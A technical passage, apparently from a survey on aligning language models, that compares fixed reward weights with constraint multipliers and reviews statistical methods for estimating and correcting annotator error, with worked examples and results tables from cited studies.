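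Developers can also combine the approaches. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) gives fixed weights to objectives that have no required level and multipliers to those that have one. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) keeps a separate multiplier for each size of spending budget, because a single multiplier could let agents overspend on small budgets and make up for it on large ones.

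### Which errors hurt which method

The next table covers the 40% model with various faulty annotators. The correct warning rate is 80%. An error-free annotator gives a response 1 if it contains a warning and 0 otherwise, and the required average score is 0.8. The fixed weight and the charge are both 1.79.

| Annotator's error | Fixed weight | Required level | Charged shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
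| None | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| All scores doubled | 96% | 40% | 40% |
| All scores halved | 62% | no solution | 62% |
| 0.3 added to every score | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Level set at 99% | 80% | 99% | 80% |
| Another panel wants at most 50% | 40% | no solution | 50% |

A wrong scale harms both methods, in opposite directions. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling the weight, so mixing overshoots. It also raises the base model's average score to 0.8, so the required level appears to be met and nothing changes. But scale doesn't matter if the required level is set on the same scale as the scores. An annotator who doubles every score and asks for an average of 1.6 still gets 80%, because the multiplier settles at half its former value. A fixed weight doesn't adjust in this way. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* lists sensitivity to scale among the main faults of weighted sums, along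 with rewards whose scores aren't comparable.

Adding the same amount to every answer's score has no effect on mixing, because it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. It does distort a required level. With 0.3 added to every score, a rate of 50% gives an average score of 0.8 instead of 0.5.

This error is common because pairwise choices depend only on differences in reward, so a reward model fitted to them has no natural zero. Huang, Li and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring an improvement over the base model's average score, which cancels the offset. In the example, requiring an improvement of 0.4 gives 80% whatever offset the annotator adds. But the result again depends on the base model. The same improvement takes a model that starts at 5% only to 45%, and a model that starts at 90% can't achieve it.

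*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead makes zero the boundary between safe and harmful answers. Annotators compare answers for harm and also label each one as safe or harmful. The "cost model", a reward model for harm, learns to give harmful answers positive scores and safe ones negative scores. This requires extra labelling and works only as well as the labels. The cost model put about 96% of test answers on the correct side of zero in the first round of training and about 85% in later rounds.

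Setting the level too high affects only the methods that use a level. The strict requirement reaches 99%, while the charge stops at 80% because its multiplier can't exceed 1.79. The outcome is worse if the level is unreachable. Suppose reviewers miss one warning in twenty at random. The measured rate can then never exceed 95%, so it always falls at least 4 points short of a 99% level. With a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by at least 4 every 1,000 updates and keeps growing until training ends, unless the developer caps it.

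Many implementations cap the multiplier, which has the same effect as penalising slack. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, restricts the multiplier to a fixed interval and tests the method on Pythia-70m, a very small language model. With a cap, the required level is no longer guaranteed. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* derives its target rate of overspending only for budgets whose multiplier is above zero and below the cap.

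In the last row, one panel wants warnings in at least 80% of answers and another in at most 50%. Mixing their rewards with equal weights cancels them out and leaves the model at 40%, which satisfies only the second panel, and the developer gets no sign that anything is wrong. Penalising violations of both levels equally gives 50%, the acceptable rate nearest the base model. With strict levels and equal step sizes, the rate would settle at 65% while both multipliers kept growing. A steadily growing multiplier is therefore a useful sign that a level is out of reach or that two levels conflict, which a developer would miss by looking only at the final warning rate.

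### Levels set where a reward stops being useful

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues use required levels to prevent over-optimization. They trained GPT-2 to continue everyday conversations, with two automatic rewards. One, METEOR, measures how closely the wording matches a human reply, and the other measures whether the reply has the same intent, such as asking a question. They judged the results by an average of other automatic measures of wording and variety instead of using human judges.

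When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose to a peak and then fell. They took the reward's value at the peak as its proper level. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differed from the levels found separately. They therefore fitted a surface to the results and used its highest point.

The most successful version keeps the model as close as possible to the base model while requiring both rewards to be exactly at their levels. Each reward has a multiplier that changes with the gap between the reward and its level, and a squashing function keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. A negative multiplier pulls a reward back down when it exceeds its level, which a fixed positive weight can't do.

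For comparison, they trained a model on a fixed weighted sum with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They chose the weights from ten trial runs, the same number they had used to find the levels. The constrained version scored higher and stayed more stable when training ran three times as long. A version that maximized the weighted sum subject to upper limits did less well, probably because the training was unstable.

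Moskovitz and colleagues also tested wrong levels, keeping the rewards the same in every run. Theirs is the only main experiment here that varies something like annotator error. With levels 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. With levels 10% too high, training ignored closeness to the base model and over-optimized the rewards. Errors in either direction did harm, even though the multipliers were bounded.

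The right levels came from the evaluation score that the method was meant to improve. A developer whose only annotators are unreliable has no such score. In a later version, Moskovitz and colleagues searched for the levels during a single training run. This saved a great deal of computation, but they still had to query the trusted score.

### Helpfulness with a limit on harm

Dai and colleagues' Safe RLHF maximizes a helpfulness reward subject to a limit on average cost. They wanted to require every answer to be safe, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead. Training alternates between updating the model and adjusting the multiplier on the cost, which rises and falls with the measured cost.

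They trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new judgements in each. The share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also found the final model more helpful. The multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement, because the later rounds also added new data, including questions researchers had written to provoke harmful answers.

The comparison with fixed weights is more informative. In the first round, Dai and colleagues also trained models on helpfulness minus cost times a fixed weight, using seven weights from 0.01 to 100. According to GPT-4's judgements, the extreme weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 were better balanced but still did worse than Safe RLHF.

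This is slightly surprising, since some fixed weight should match any constrained solution. The best weight may have fallen between those they tried. A changing weight may also lead training along a better path, or training may have stopped before either method reached its optimum. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Setting separate levels for helpfulness and safety requires separate judgements, and annotators agreed more often when they made them. They agreed with one another 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they rated the two independently, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference. Asking two questions removed some of the disagreement that came from weighing one quality against the other. The main experiments did not vary the annotators' errors.

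### Rates as requirements

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) states its requirements as rates. Each cost is 1 when an output breaks a rule and 0 when it doesn't, which fixes its scale and zero point. A limit of 0.01 therefore means that at most 1% of outputs may break the rule. The multipliers, including one for the main reward, add up to 1, so when a constraint is hard to meet, its weight rises and the weight left for everything else falls.

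They trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B, a model that handles images and text, to plan a car's path, and required 99% compliance with three driving rules. The main reward covered qualities such as progress along the route. They compared this approach with equal fixed weights and with weights tuned to the starting model's faults, which gave a weight of 0.8 to staying within the drivable area. The table gives results on difficult real scenes. A scene's overall score is zero if the car breaks a rule.

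| Training | No at-fault collision | Stays in drivable area | Right direction | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 95.3% | 78.9% | 97.8% | 83.6% | 0.651 |
| Equal fixed weights | 90.8% | 66.1% | 90.0% | 95.4% | 0.490 |
| Tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 97.1% | 89.0% | 0.623 |
| Required levels | 95.7% | 92.8% | 98.9% | 79.6% | 0.774 |

Both sets of fixed weights made the car faster and less safe than before training, while required levels made it slower and safer. Because only two sets of weights were tried, this is better evidence that good weights are hard to guess than that none would have worked. The constrained model also missed its 99% levels on these scenes, which were harder than ordinary driving, and fell 6 points short for the drivable area.

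Multiplying the rules into a single reward, so that any violation made the reward zero, gave an overall score of 0.612. A plan that broke one rule got the same reward as a plan that broke all of them, so the model had little to learn from.

Girgis and colleagues also found that a signal's multiplier may not reflect its actual weight. GRPO divides the rewards of a group of answers by their standard deviation. If the developer adds the signals up before this step, each one counts in proportion to its multiplier times its standard deviation. The standard deviation is 0.5 for a rule that half the answers break but about 0.1 for a rule that 1% break, so the same multiplier gives the second rule about a fifth as much weight relative to the other signals.

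Dividing each signal by its own standard deviation before adding them removes this effect. It raised the constrained model's overall score from 0.743 to 0.774, and it also helped when the weights were fixed. However, training then no longer follows the exact gradient of the Lagrangian, so *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* omits the division.

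In a test on school mathematics, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and set required levels for correctness and format. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 88.7% of questions correctly, averaging 257 tokens per answer. Another method, which normalizes several rewards separately and then adds them, shortened the answers to 127 tokens, but only 76.8% were correct. Short answers are easier to produce than correct ones, so without a required level for correctness, training favoured brevity over accuracy. PPO with learned multipliers did about as well as the method of Girgis and colleagues, with 89.1% correct at an average of 328 tokens.

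Programs and a driving simulator supplied all these signals, so the experiments don't show how well the method works with a fallible annotator. *CAPO* (2026) reports a similar advantage over fixed weights when a developer changes an agent's written instructions but not the model. Neither fixed weights nor fixed penalties kept the constraints satisfied across its test domains.

### When the model can't be just any distribution

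The match between levels and weights holds over all distributions, but a developer trains a network with limited capacity. Suppose that training can reach only three models:

| Model | Warning rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10 |
| B | 80% | 6 |
| C | 100% | 5 |

If the required warning rate is 80%, B is the best choice, but no weight on warnings gives it the highest score. B beats A only if the weight is above 10, and it beats C only if the weight is below 5. This can't happen when every distribution is available, because using A a third of the time and C the rest also gives an 80% warning rate, with an average helpfulness of 6.67, which is higher than B's. But a single network may be unable to imitate that mixture.

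In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning. A central argument is that there may be no coefficient for which the model both satisfies the constraints and performs as well as they allow. They also object to the effort needed to tune the coefficients.

The argument is right about fixed weights, but it partly applies to learned multipliers too. In the example, the multiplier would rise until training switched from A to C, then fall until it switched back, near a weight of 8.3. The rate could average 80% over training while every individual model had a rate of 40% or 100%. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method. The standard guarantee covers the average of the models that training passes through, but a developer normally deploys the last one.

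Huang, Li and colleagues tested how large the gap is for real networks. They calculated weights for eight required safety improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4 points, using 128 answers from Alpaca-7B to each of 1,000 prompts. They then used the DPO loss to train a model with each weight. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones across this range. With fewer than about 100 answers per prompt, the calculated weights were too high, especially when the required improvement was large. This is probably because a small sample contains few very safe answers, which makes a given weight look less effective than it is.

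*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) tested larger requirements on the same model, from 3 to 9. A weight calculated once from the base model fell short of the smaller requirements and overshot the larger ones. The paper's method instead updates the weight repeatedly, using the models produced during training. The paper proves a limit on how far the result can be from the best constrained model, which depends on how closely the network can approximate an arbitrary distribution. It also reports training LLaMA2-7B under two constraints at once. Repeated updates are probably the better choice for a developer who needs to hit a level precisely, while a single calculation gives a good initial weight with little compute.

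Recent theory has focused on whether the updates converge. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that earlier methods had only experimental support and proves that its two algorithms converge to the best solution. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring every model that runs during training, including the slightly altered copies that collect feedback, to satisfy the constraints. This matters when people see answers from a model whose multiplier is still rising.

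Even after training converges, the developer can only estimate the average from samples. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. For example, a developer who checks 500 answers needs to find warnings in about 83% of them to be 95% confident that the model's warning rate is at least 80%.

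Errors in the scores are harder to bound. Huang, Li and colleagues prove that their method misses a required level by at most an amount proportional to the error in the safety scores. They measure that error on pairs of the base model's answers to the same prompt, so an offset shared by both answers doesn't count. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) estimates each annotator's reward from comparisons and separates the estimation error from the error caused by stopping the calculation early. The estimation error halves with four times as many comparisons. Like χPO's guarantee, this one assumes the annotators' preferences are correct, so it doesn't cover systematic error. Huang, Li and colleagues and *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* both leave robustness to imperfect reward and safety models for future work.

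## Deciding how far to trust an annotator

Every method so far needs a figure for how wrong the annotator may be, expressed as slack, a penalty weight, a noise level or a cap on a multiplier. Developers have mostly guessed this figure. They can estimate it from a sample of checked answers for some kinds of error, and from the pattern of agreement among annotators for others, although the annotators' judgements alone can't reveal a mistake they all share.

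It helps to know first what slack has to achieve. Let t be the right distribution, p the base model and q its projection onto the allowed set. If the allowed set contains t, then

KL(t ‖ p) ≥ KL(t ‖ q) + KL(q ‖ p)

This extends the version of Pythagoras's theorem in distributional control from exact averages to averages with slack. As long as the slack is wide enough to include the right averages, moving to the projection brings the model closer to the right distribution by at least the distance moved, so the constraint can't do harm. Extra slack makes the constraint less useful but no less safe.

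### Slack from a sample

Suppose an expert takes 200 randomly chosen questions about medicines and decides, for each one, whether a good answer would carry a dosage warning. The expert says yes to 160 of them, or 80%. If those decisions are right, the only error comes from having looked at 200 questions and not all of them. Hoeffding's inequality limits this error for m independent samples, whatever the true rate is:

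P( |sample rate − true rate| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2m), which is 0.096 for m = 200. The developer can therefore allow about 10 points of slack, and the projection then moves the model from 40% to 70%. With at least 95% confidence, this brings the model closer to the right distribution by 0.18 nats or more. Halving the slack takes four times as many answers, and a slack of 1 point takes about 18,400 answers.

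The inequality gives a wide margin because it has to hold for every possible rate. Near 80%, the normal approximation gives about 5.5 points. The difference matters more for rare behaviour. If the sample rate is 1%, a slack of 10 points covers almost any rate of interest, while the normal approximation gives about 1.4 points.

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, worked out what such slack does to the multipliers. They were mapping where bird species live in North America. Each output was a cell of the map, the features described its climate and terrain, and the samples were recorded sightings. Studies of this kind often have a hundred sightings or fewer. The average of a feature over so few sightings almost never equals its true average, so a constraint that demands an exact match excludes the true distribution. They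 therefore let the average of feature j miss by up to βⱼ. In the dual problem, these widths become a penalty on the multipliers:

minimize over λ: −(average of ln q_λ over the sample) + Σ βⱼ|λⱼ|

The penalty is the ε‖λ‖* term from the dual in posterior regularization (PR), with a separate width for each feature. The less certain an average is, the larger the penalty per unit of its multiplier.

Dudík and colleagues also prove that if every sample average is within βⱼ of the truth, the result is at most 2Σβⱼ|λⱼ| nats worse than any other distribution of the same exponential form with multipliers λⱼ. For the warnings, this bound is 2 × 0.096 × 1.79 = 0.34 nats, about as much as the constraint could gain. The real risk is much smaller. If the right rate is 80% and an unlucky sample shows 70.4%, the projection stops at 60.8%, 0.09 nats from the right distribution.

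With several constraints, all the widths have to hold at once, so for k features measured on the same sample the formula becomes √(ln(40k) / 2m). This gives a width of 14 points for 100 features and 200 answers. In their bird experiments, Dudík and colleagues made each width proportional to the feature's standard deviation divided by √m, which left only one constant to tune and gave rarer features smaller widths.

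### Correcting for known error rates

Experts are expensive, so developers usually have a classifier or another language model count the warnings. Suppose such a judge catches 90% of real warnings and falsely reports a warning in 20% of the answers that lack one. If the true rate is t, the judge reports

observed rate = 0.9t + 0.2(1 − t)

At a true rate of 60%, the judge counts 54% correctly and 8% falsely, for an observed rate of 62%. The two kinds of error nearly cancel there, but they don't elsewhere. The judge reads 48% for the base model, whose true rate is 40%, and 76% for a model that has reached 80%. Anyone who knows the two error rates can undo the distortion:

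t = (observed rate − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2)

This is the same calculation that recovers a true average from randomized survey answers.

Dividing by 0.7 also enlarges any error in the observed rate, so a sampling error of 9.6 points becomes 13.7 points in the corrected rate. The judge's error rates are themselves estimates. If each could be off by 5 points, an observed 62% is compatible with any true rate from (0.62 − 0.25)/(0.95 − 0.25), or 53%, to (0.62 − 0.15)/(0.85 − 0.15), or 67%. With both sources of error, 200 judged answers only place the true rate between 39% and 81%. Running the judge on 20,000 answers reduces the sampling error to 1.4 points but does not reduce the 7 points that come from uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

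By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating each of the judge's error rates to within 5 points takes about 740 checked answers that contain a warning and 740 that don't. An expert who checked 1,480 randomly chosen answers instead would know the warning rate to within 3.5 points without using a judge. The correction therefore saves work only if the developer can reuse the judge, for example on every new version of the model.

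Reusing the judge's measured error rates is risky when its verdict is also the constraint feature. In the base model, the judge flags 48% of answers, and three quarters of those really contain a warning. A developer who wants a true rate of 80% would use the base model's error rates to calculate a target of 76% flagged. But the projection raises the probability of all flagged answers by the same factor, so a quarter of them still have no warning, and the true rate reaches only 59%. The correction fails because it assumes that the judge still flags 20% of the answers without a warning, when after the projection it flags 46% of them. Even if every answer were flagged, the true rate would be only 75%. The developer therefore has to measure the error rates again on the new model's answers, or check the result with a second judge whose mistakes are unrelated to the first judge's.

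### Estimating reliability from agreement

When nobody has checked any answers, the only evidence about annotators is how they agree and disagree. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to use it. Their example was a patient record in which several observers note the same fact and nobody knows the true response. For each annotator j, their model has a table e_j(k | c), the probability of reporting k when the truth is c. It also has the overall frequency p_c of each true answer. Estimation alternates between two steps:

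1. For each case, set the probability that the truth is c in proportion to p_c multiplied by e_j(report | c) for every annotator j.
2. Treat these probabilities as fractional labels and recount. The new e_j(k | c) is the share of the weight on c for which annotator j reported k, and the new p_c is the average weight on c.

The method assumes independent errors when it multiplies in step 1. For a given truth, one annotator's mistake must not change the probability that another annotator makes a mistake too.

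Under that assumption, agreement reveals accuracy. In the simplest case, there are two labels and each annotator is equally accurate on both. Two annotators with accuracies a₁ and a₂ agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations in three unknowns. If the pairs agree 74%, 66% and 62% of the time, the accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would fit equally well, so the developer also has to assume that the annotators do better than chance.

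The result doesn't hold when annotators share mistakes. Suppose the first annotator is right 90% of the time, while the other two are right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes. The first agrees with each of the others 66% of the time, and they agree with each other every time. Solving the equations gives the first annotator an accuracy of 66% and the other two an accuracy of 100%, which ranks the best annotator last. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the wrong solution fits the data perfectly.

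Four annotators give six pairwise agreement rates but only four accuracies to explain them, so some kinds of dependence can be detected. In *Learning Dependency Structures for Weak Supervision Models*, Varma, Sala and colleagues (2019) estimate from unlabelled data which sources depend on one another. On tasks such as extracting relations from text, their method scored up to 4.64 F1 points higher than methods that assume independence. However, according to *End-to-End Weak Supervision* (2021), existing methods can lose a good deal of accuracy when the estimated structure is wrong. And if every annotator has the same bias, the data look exactly as they would if the biased answers were correct, so no analysis of agreement can detect the bias.

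### Preparing for the worst labelling

Another approach needs only a limit on how often each annotator is wrong, and makes no assumption about how their mistakes are related. Balsubramani and Freund (2015), in *Optimally Combining Classifiers Using Unlabeled Data*, describe the problem as a game. A predictor assigns every case a label, or a probability for each label. An opponent then chooses any set of correct labels that keeps each annotator within its error limit. The best prediction is the one that makes the fewest errors when the opponent makes the choice that is worst for it.

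An error limit is an expectation constraint on the hidden labels, so the game uses the same kind of knowledge as PR. PR would choose the allowed labelling closest to the base model, while the game is designed to find predictions that work well whichever allowed labelling is correct.

Balsubramani and Freund illustrate the value of diversity with three annotators who judge three cases and make one mistake each. If they split two to one in every case, the majority must be right every time, because a single wrong majority would push the total above three mistakes. If all three give identical answers, combining them does not improve accuracy. The error rates are the same in both situations, but comparing the annotators' answers is enough to tell them apart, without any correct labels.

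A majority vote fails in a larger example with six annotators and six cases. Three annotators are each right in four cases, and no two of them are wrong in the same case. The other three are each right in five cases, but they are all wrong in the same case, which one of the first group also gets wrong. A vote among all six gets that case wrong, as does a vote among only the three more accurate annotators. Balsubramani and Freund's method gives the second group no weight and labels every case correctly. In the earlier example of the two annotators with identical mistakes, the method would follow the good annotator throughout if the error limits were 10%, 30% and 30%.

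In *Adversarial Label Learning*, Arachie and Huang (2018) use the same idea to train a classifier. They object that PR and generalized expectation criteria (GE) let a developer state how often a source is wrong but don't explicitly consider that the sources' errors may combine to mislead the model. Their training alternates between finding the labels that maximize the classifier's error within the error limits and adjusting the classifier to reduce that error. If the limits are correct, the true labels are among those allowed, so the classifier's real error on the training data can't exceed the worst-case error.

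They tested this on 11 two-way classification tasks. Each annotator was a simple program that used only one feature of the data, such as one pixel of an image. The table shows the percentage of test cases classified correctly on five of the tasks, using three annotators. In the last column, they replaced every true error rate with a guess of 30%.

| Task | Best single annotator | Trained on averaged labels | GE | Worst-case, true error rates | Worst-case, all set to 30% |
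|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandals or ankle boots | 68.8 | 71.9 | 50.0 | 92.4 | 90.1 |
| Coats or bags | 68.4 | 74.0 | 50.0 | 84.0 | 80.2 |
| Credit risk | 65.9 | 60.7 | 42.4 | 69.7 | 61.0 |
| Soil type from satellite images | 88.0 | 91.6 | 99.2 | 93.6 | 98.2 |
| Fetal heart-rate patterns | 94.6 | 94.2 | 63.3 | 80.3 | 65.7 |

The worst-case method did far better than its annotators on the clothing images. On the heart-rate task, though, one annotator was right 94.6% of the time, and the method reached only 80.3%. The method's accuracy fell to 65.7% when the developers set that annotator's error limit at 30% instead of about 5%. Because it prepares for the worst case, the method makes poor use of a good annotator, especially one whom the developer underrates. If the limits are too strict, no labelling satisfies them all and training can't converge.

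Shared errors can't explain why GE failed on the sandals task, because Arachie and Huang's version of GE also scored 50% with only one annotator. Their separate test on the heart-rate task better isolates the effect of shared errors. In it, they combined one good annotator with a growing number of copies of a bad one. The worst-case method's accuracy stayed fairly stable, the averaging method's declined steadily, and GE's fell quickly to chance.

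Later work obtains the error limits from a small set of correct labels, as Balsubramani and Freund also proposed. In *Semi-Supervised Aggregation of Dependent Weak Supervision Sources with Performance Guarantees* (2021), Mazzetto, Sam and colleagues select small groups of annotators whose majority vote has a provably low error rate, without assuming that the annotators' errors are independent. They tested the method on 45 image-classification tasks and found that, where the annotators were inaccurate, it was on average 15 points more accurate than a version of Dawid and Skene's model that also used the correct labels. In *Adversarial Multiclass Learning under Weak Supervision with Performance Guarantees*, Mazzetto, Cousins and colleagues extend the worst-case training to more than two classes and to annotators whose labels are correlated in any way.

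### Correcting single preference labels

Preference datasets often contain only one judgement per pair. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, study what happens when a fixed share ε of these judgements is reversed at random. Let L be the ordinary loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) for a pair as the annotator labelled it, and L′ the loss for the same pair with the label reversed. There are two simple ways to allow for mistakes:

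smoothed loss = (1 − ε)L + εL′

corrected loss = ( (1 − ε)L − εL′ ) / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels. The annotator gives the correct label with probability 1 − ε and the reversed one with probability ε. If the losses on these two labels are A and B, the terms in B cancel in the average and A is multiplied by ((1 − ε)² − ε²)/(1 − 2ε), which equals 1. The correction for a judge's error rates adjusts a rate in the same way, with 1 − ε as the share of warnings caught and ε as the share falsely reported.

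The table below compares the losses on the earlier DPO example when annotators reverse 10% of the labels. The model in that example already favours the better answer by a gap of 3. Positive numbers mean that a loss widens this gap, and negative numbers mean that it narrows it.

| Loss | Push from a correct label | Push from a reversed label | Average push |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on clean labels | 0.05 | none | 0.05 |
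| DPO on noisy labels | 0.05 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| Smoothed | −0.05 | −0.85 | −0.13 |
| Corrected | 0.17 | −1.08 | 0.05 |

If every clean label would favour the same answer, ordinary DPO on the noisy labels settles at a gap of 2.2 and the smoothed loss at 1.5, because smoothing further weakens a preference that the reversed labels have already weakened. The corrected loss restores the push that clean labels would give by pushing harder on every label, right or wrong. For a pair that appears only once, the push continues however wide the gap becomes. A network that can memorize individual pairs may therefore fit mistaken labels more strongly than it would under ordinary DPO.

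Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, for a simplified class of models and when the base model has good coverage, the estimation error grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), where ε is the reversal rate. Reaching the same quality therefore takes 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data, which is 1.6 times as much at a reversal rate of 10% and 25 times as much at 40%.

They tested the losses by training GPT-2 large to write positive film reviews, with an automatic sentiment score as the true reward and 40% of the labels reversed. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 0.99 for the corrected loss, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for the smoothed loss. Ordinary DPO also reached 0.99 when trained on clean labels. This test suits the corrected loss very well because the reversals were random and the researchers knew their rate. For real preferences about dialogue, they assumed a reversal rate of 10%. Llama-2-7B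 improved its win rate over the initial model by 51% with the corrected loss, 46% with ordinary DPO and 39% with the smoothed loss.

The developer has to estimate the reversal rate, and the preferences alone don't reveal it. If annotators choose one answer 73% of the time, the reward gap between the two answers is 1 if they make no mistakes and 2 if they reverse 20% of their labels. Overestimating the annotators' errors therefore makes the model treat close calls as clear preferences.

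### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate reliability during training, by a method close to Dawid and Skene's. Each annotator k has a reliability η_k, the probability that a label from that annotator is correct. Let P be the probability, according to the model being trained, that the answer the annotator chose really is the better one. Training repeats three steps:

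1. Compute the probability that each label is correct, w = Pη_k / ( Pη_k + (1 − P)(1 − η_k) ).
2. Update the model, using the label as given with weight w and the reversed label with weight 1 − w.
3. Move η_k toward the average of w over that annotator's labels.

For an annotator with a reliability of 0.9, w is 0.9 when the model's P for a pair is 50%. If P is only 5%, w falls to 0.32, and the pair counts mostly as evidence for the answer the annotator rejected.

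Dawid and Skene compare annotators with one another. This is impossible when each pair has only one judgement, so RE-PO compares each annotator with the language model instead. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's own probabilities already match the true preferences. They acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could lead the method to trust incorrect labels. A bias shared by the annotators could have a similar effect. If most of them reward false reassurance, the model learns to prefer it, and the method assigns low reliabilities to the few who object.

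Their main experiments used two small models. The table gives the models' win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as scored by an AI judge and corrected for answer length.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 21.1% | 29.7% |
| DPO | 28.5% | 40.8% |
| Smoothed loss | 29.7% | 41.3% |
| Corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues | 28.1% | 37.3% |
| RE-PO with the DPO loss | 35.5% | 44.1% |

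The corrected loss had an advantage with artificial noise but not on these data. RE-PO also improved most of the other losses that Cao and colleagues tried, though simple smoothing did better in a few cases.

The 7-point gain for Mistral is probably too optimistic, because it depends on starting the reliability at 0.9 and updating it at a particular speed. With other settings, the win rate on the same benchmark was between 30.1% and 33.4%. The datasets also didn't record who made each judgement, so the method treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. The results show that discounting doubtful labels helps, but not whether the method can tell good annotators from bad ones.

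Another experiment used MultiPref, a dataset that identifies its 227 human annotators, so RE-PO could estimate a separate reliability for each. RE-PO raised the win rate from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral and from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama. Cao and colleagues also tested the estimates by adding random errors to the labels of one or two simulated annotators, and the estimated reliabilities closely followed the true ones. GPT-4o supplied the reference labels for this test, so the "true" reliabilities measure agreement with another AI model.

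### How often annotators are wrong

Agreement is much easier to measure than error, because measuring error requires someone who knows the right answer. In the studies of preference data described earlier, two annotators typically agreed on about 70% of pairs. If every pair has a better answer, at least one annotator is wrong whenever two disagree, so their average error rate is at least 15%. If their errors are independent and equally frequent, the rate is about 18%. If they tend to make the same mistakes, the error rate could be far higher at the same level of agreement.

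Cao and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that between 20% and 40% of the pairs in modern preference datasets may be corrupted or inconsistent. The estimate combines mistakes with honest differences of opinion, which call for different remedies. The 2024 study also found that raising label noise by 10 points can lower a trained model's win rate by tens of points. In MultiPref, RE-PO assigned most of the 227 annotators a reliability close to 1 and a smaller group clearly lower values. The pattern held under different starting assumptions. Because these values measure agreement with the trained model, a low one may indicate carelessness, unusual taste or better judgement than the majority's.

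Some labelling mistakes are obvious. One prompt in Cao and colleagues' data asked for the topic of a text as a number from 1 to 14, and nothing else. The answer labelled as better gave the right number, then invented and solved a series of further problems, some of them wrongly. The rejected answer gave the same number and a short explanation. RE-PO estimated the probability that this label was correct at under 4%.

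AI judges make systematic errors too. One well-known error is a preference for long answers, and AlpacaEval 2 reports a second win rate that corrects for it. For one of the Llama models in Cao and colleagues' experiments, the correction changes the win rate from 38.7% to 48.1%. This bias can be removed because someone suspected it and length is easy to measure. Cao and colleagues repeated their MultiPref evaluation with a different AI judge and found similar gains, which makes it less likely that the result depends on one judge's biases, although both judges could share a bias.

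### Constraining the rate or correcting the labels

A constraint on an average works best when an annotator's mistakes cancel. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers should carry a warning, and a reviewer overlooks 100 of these and wrongly asks for a warning on 100 others. A fifth of the labels are wrong, but the reviewer's overall rate is still the correct 80%. A developer who uses only this rate can ignore the mistakes and doesn't need to estimate how common they are. Correcting for a random error rate of 20% would wrongly raise the rate to (0.8 − 0.2)/(1 − 0.4), or 100%. That correction assumes the reviewer is equally likely to mislabel both kinds of answer, but this reviewer mislabels an eighth of the answers that need a warning and half of those that don't.

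An average also gives a network very little to memorize. In *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on deliberately corrupted labels, using a loss that accounted for the exact error rates. With 80% noise in a ten-class task, accuracy was 68.4% after full training but 72.0% when training stopped early. Even with the right correction, the network went on to memorize individual wrong labels.

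Keeping each annotator's labels separate is more useful when one annotator is much worse than the rest. If one of five reviewers asks for a warning in every answer, the pooled rate rises from 80% to 84%, and a constraint built on that rate includes the extra 4 points. With separate labels, we can see that this reviewer gives every answer the same label, so Dawid and Skene's method would ignore that reviewer's reports.

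If all the reviewers lean the same way, neither approach can detect it. Suppose the right rate is 65%, but everyone who reviews answers has worked in the same poisons unit and puts it at 80%. An audit of 200 answers by one of them gives a range of 70% to 90%, which excludes the right rate, and an audit of 2,000 narrows the range to 77% to 83%. Dawid and Skene's method would rate the reviewers as highly reliable, and so would RE-PO once the model had learned their preferences. Worst-case methods would also fail if the developer measured the error limits against labels from the same unit.

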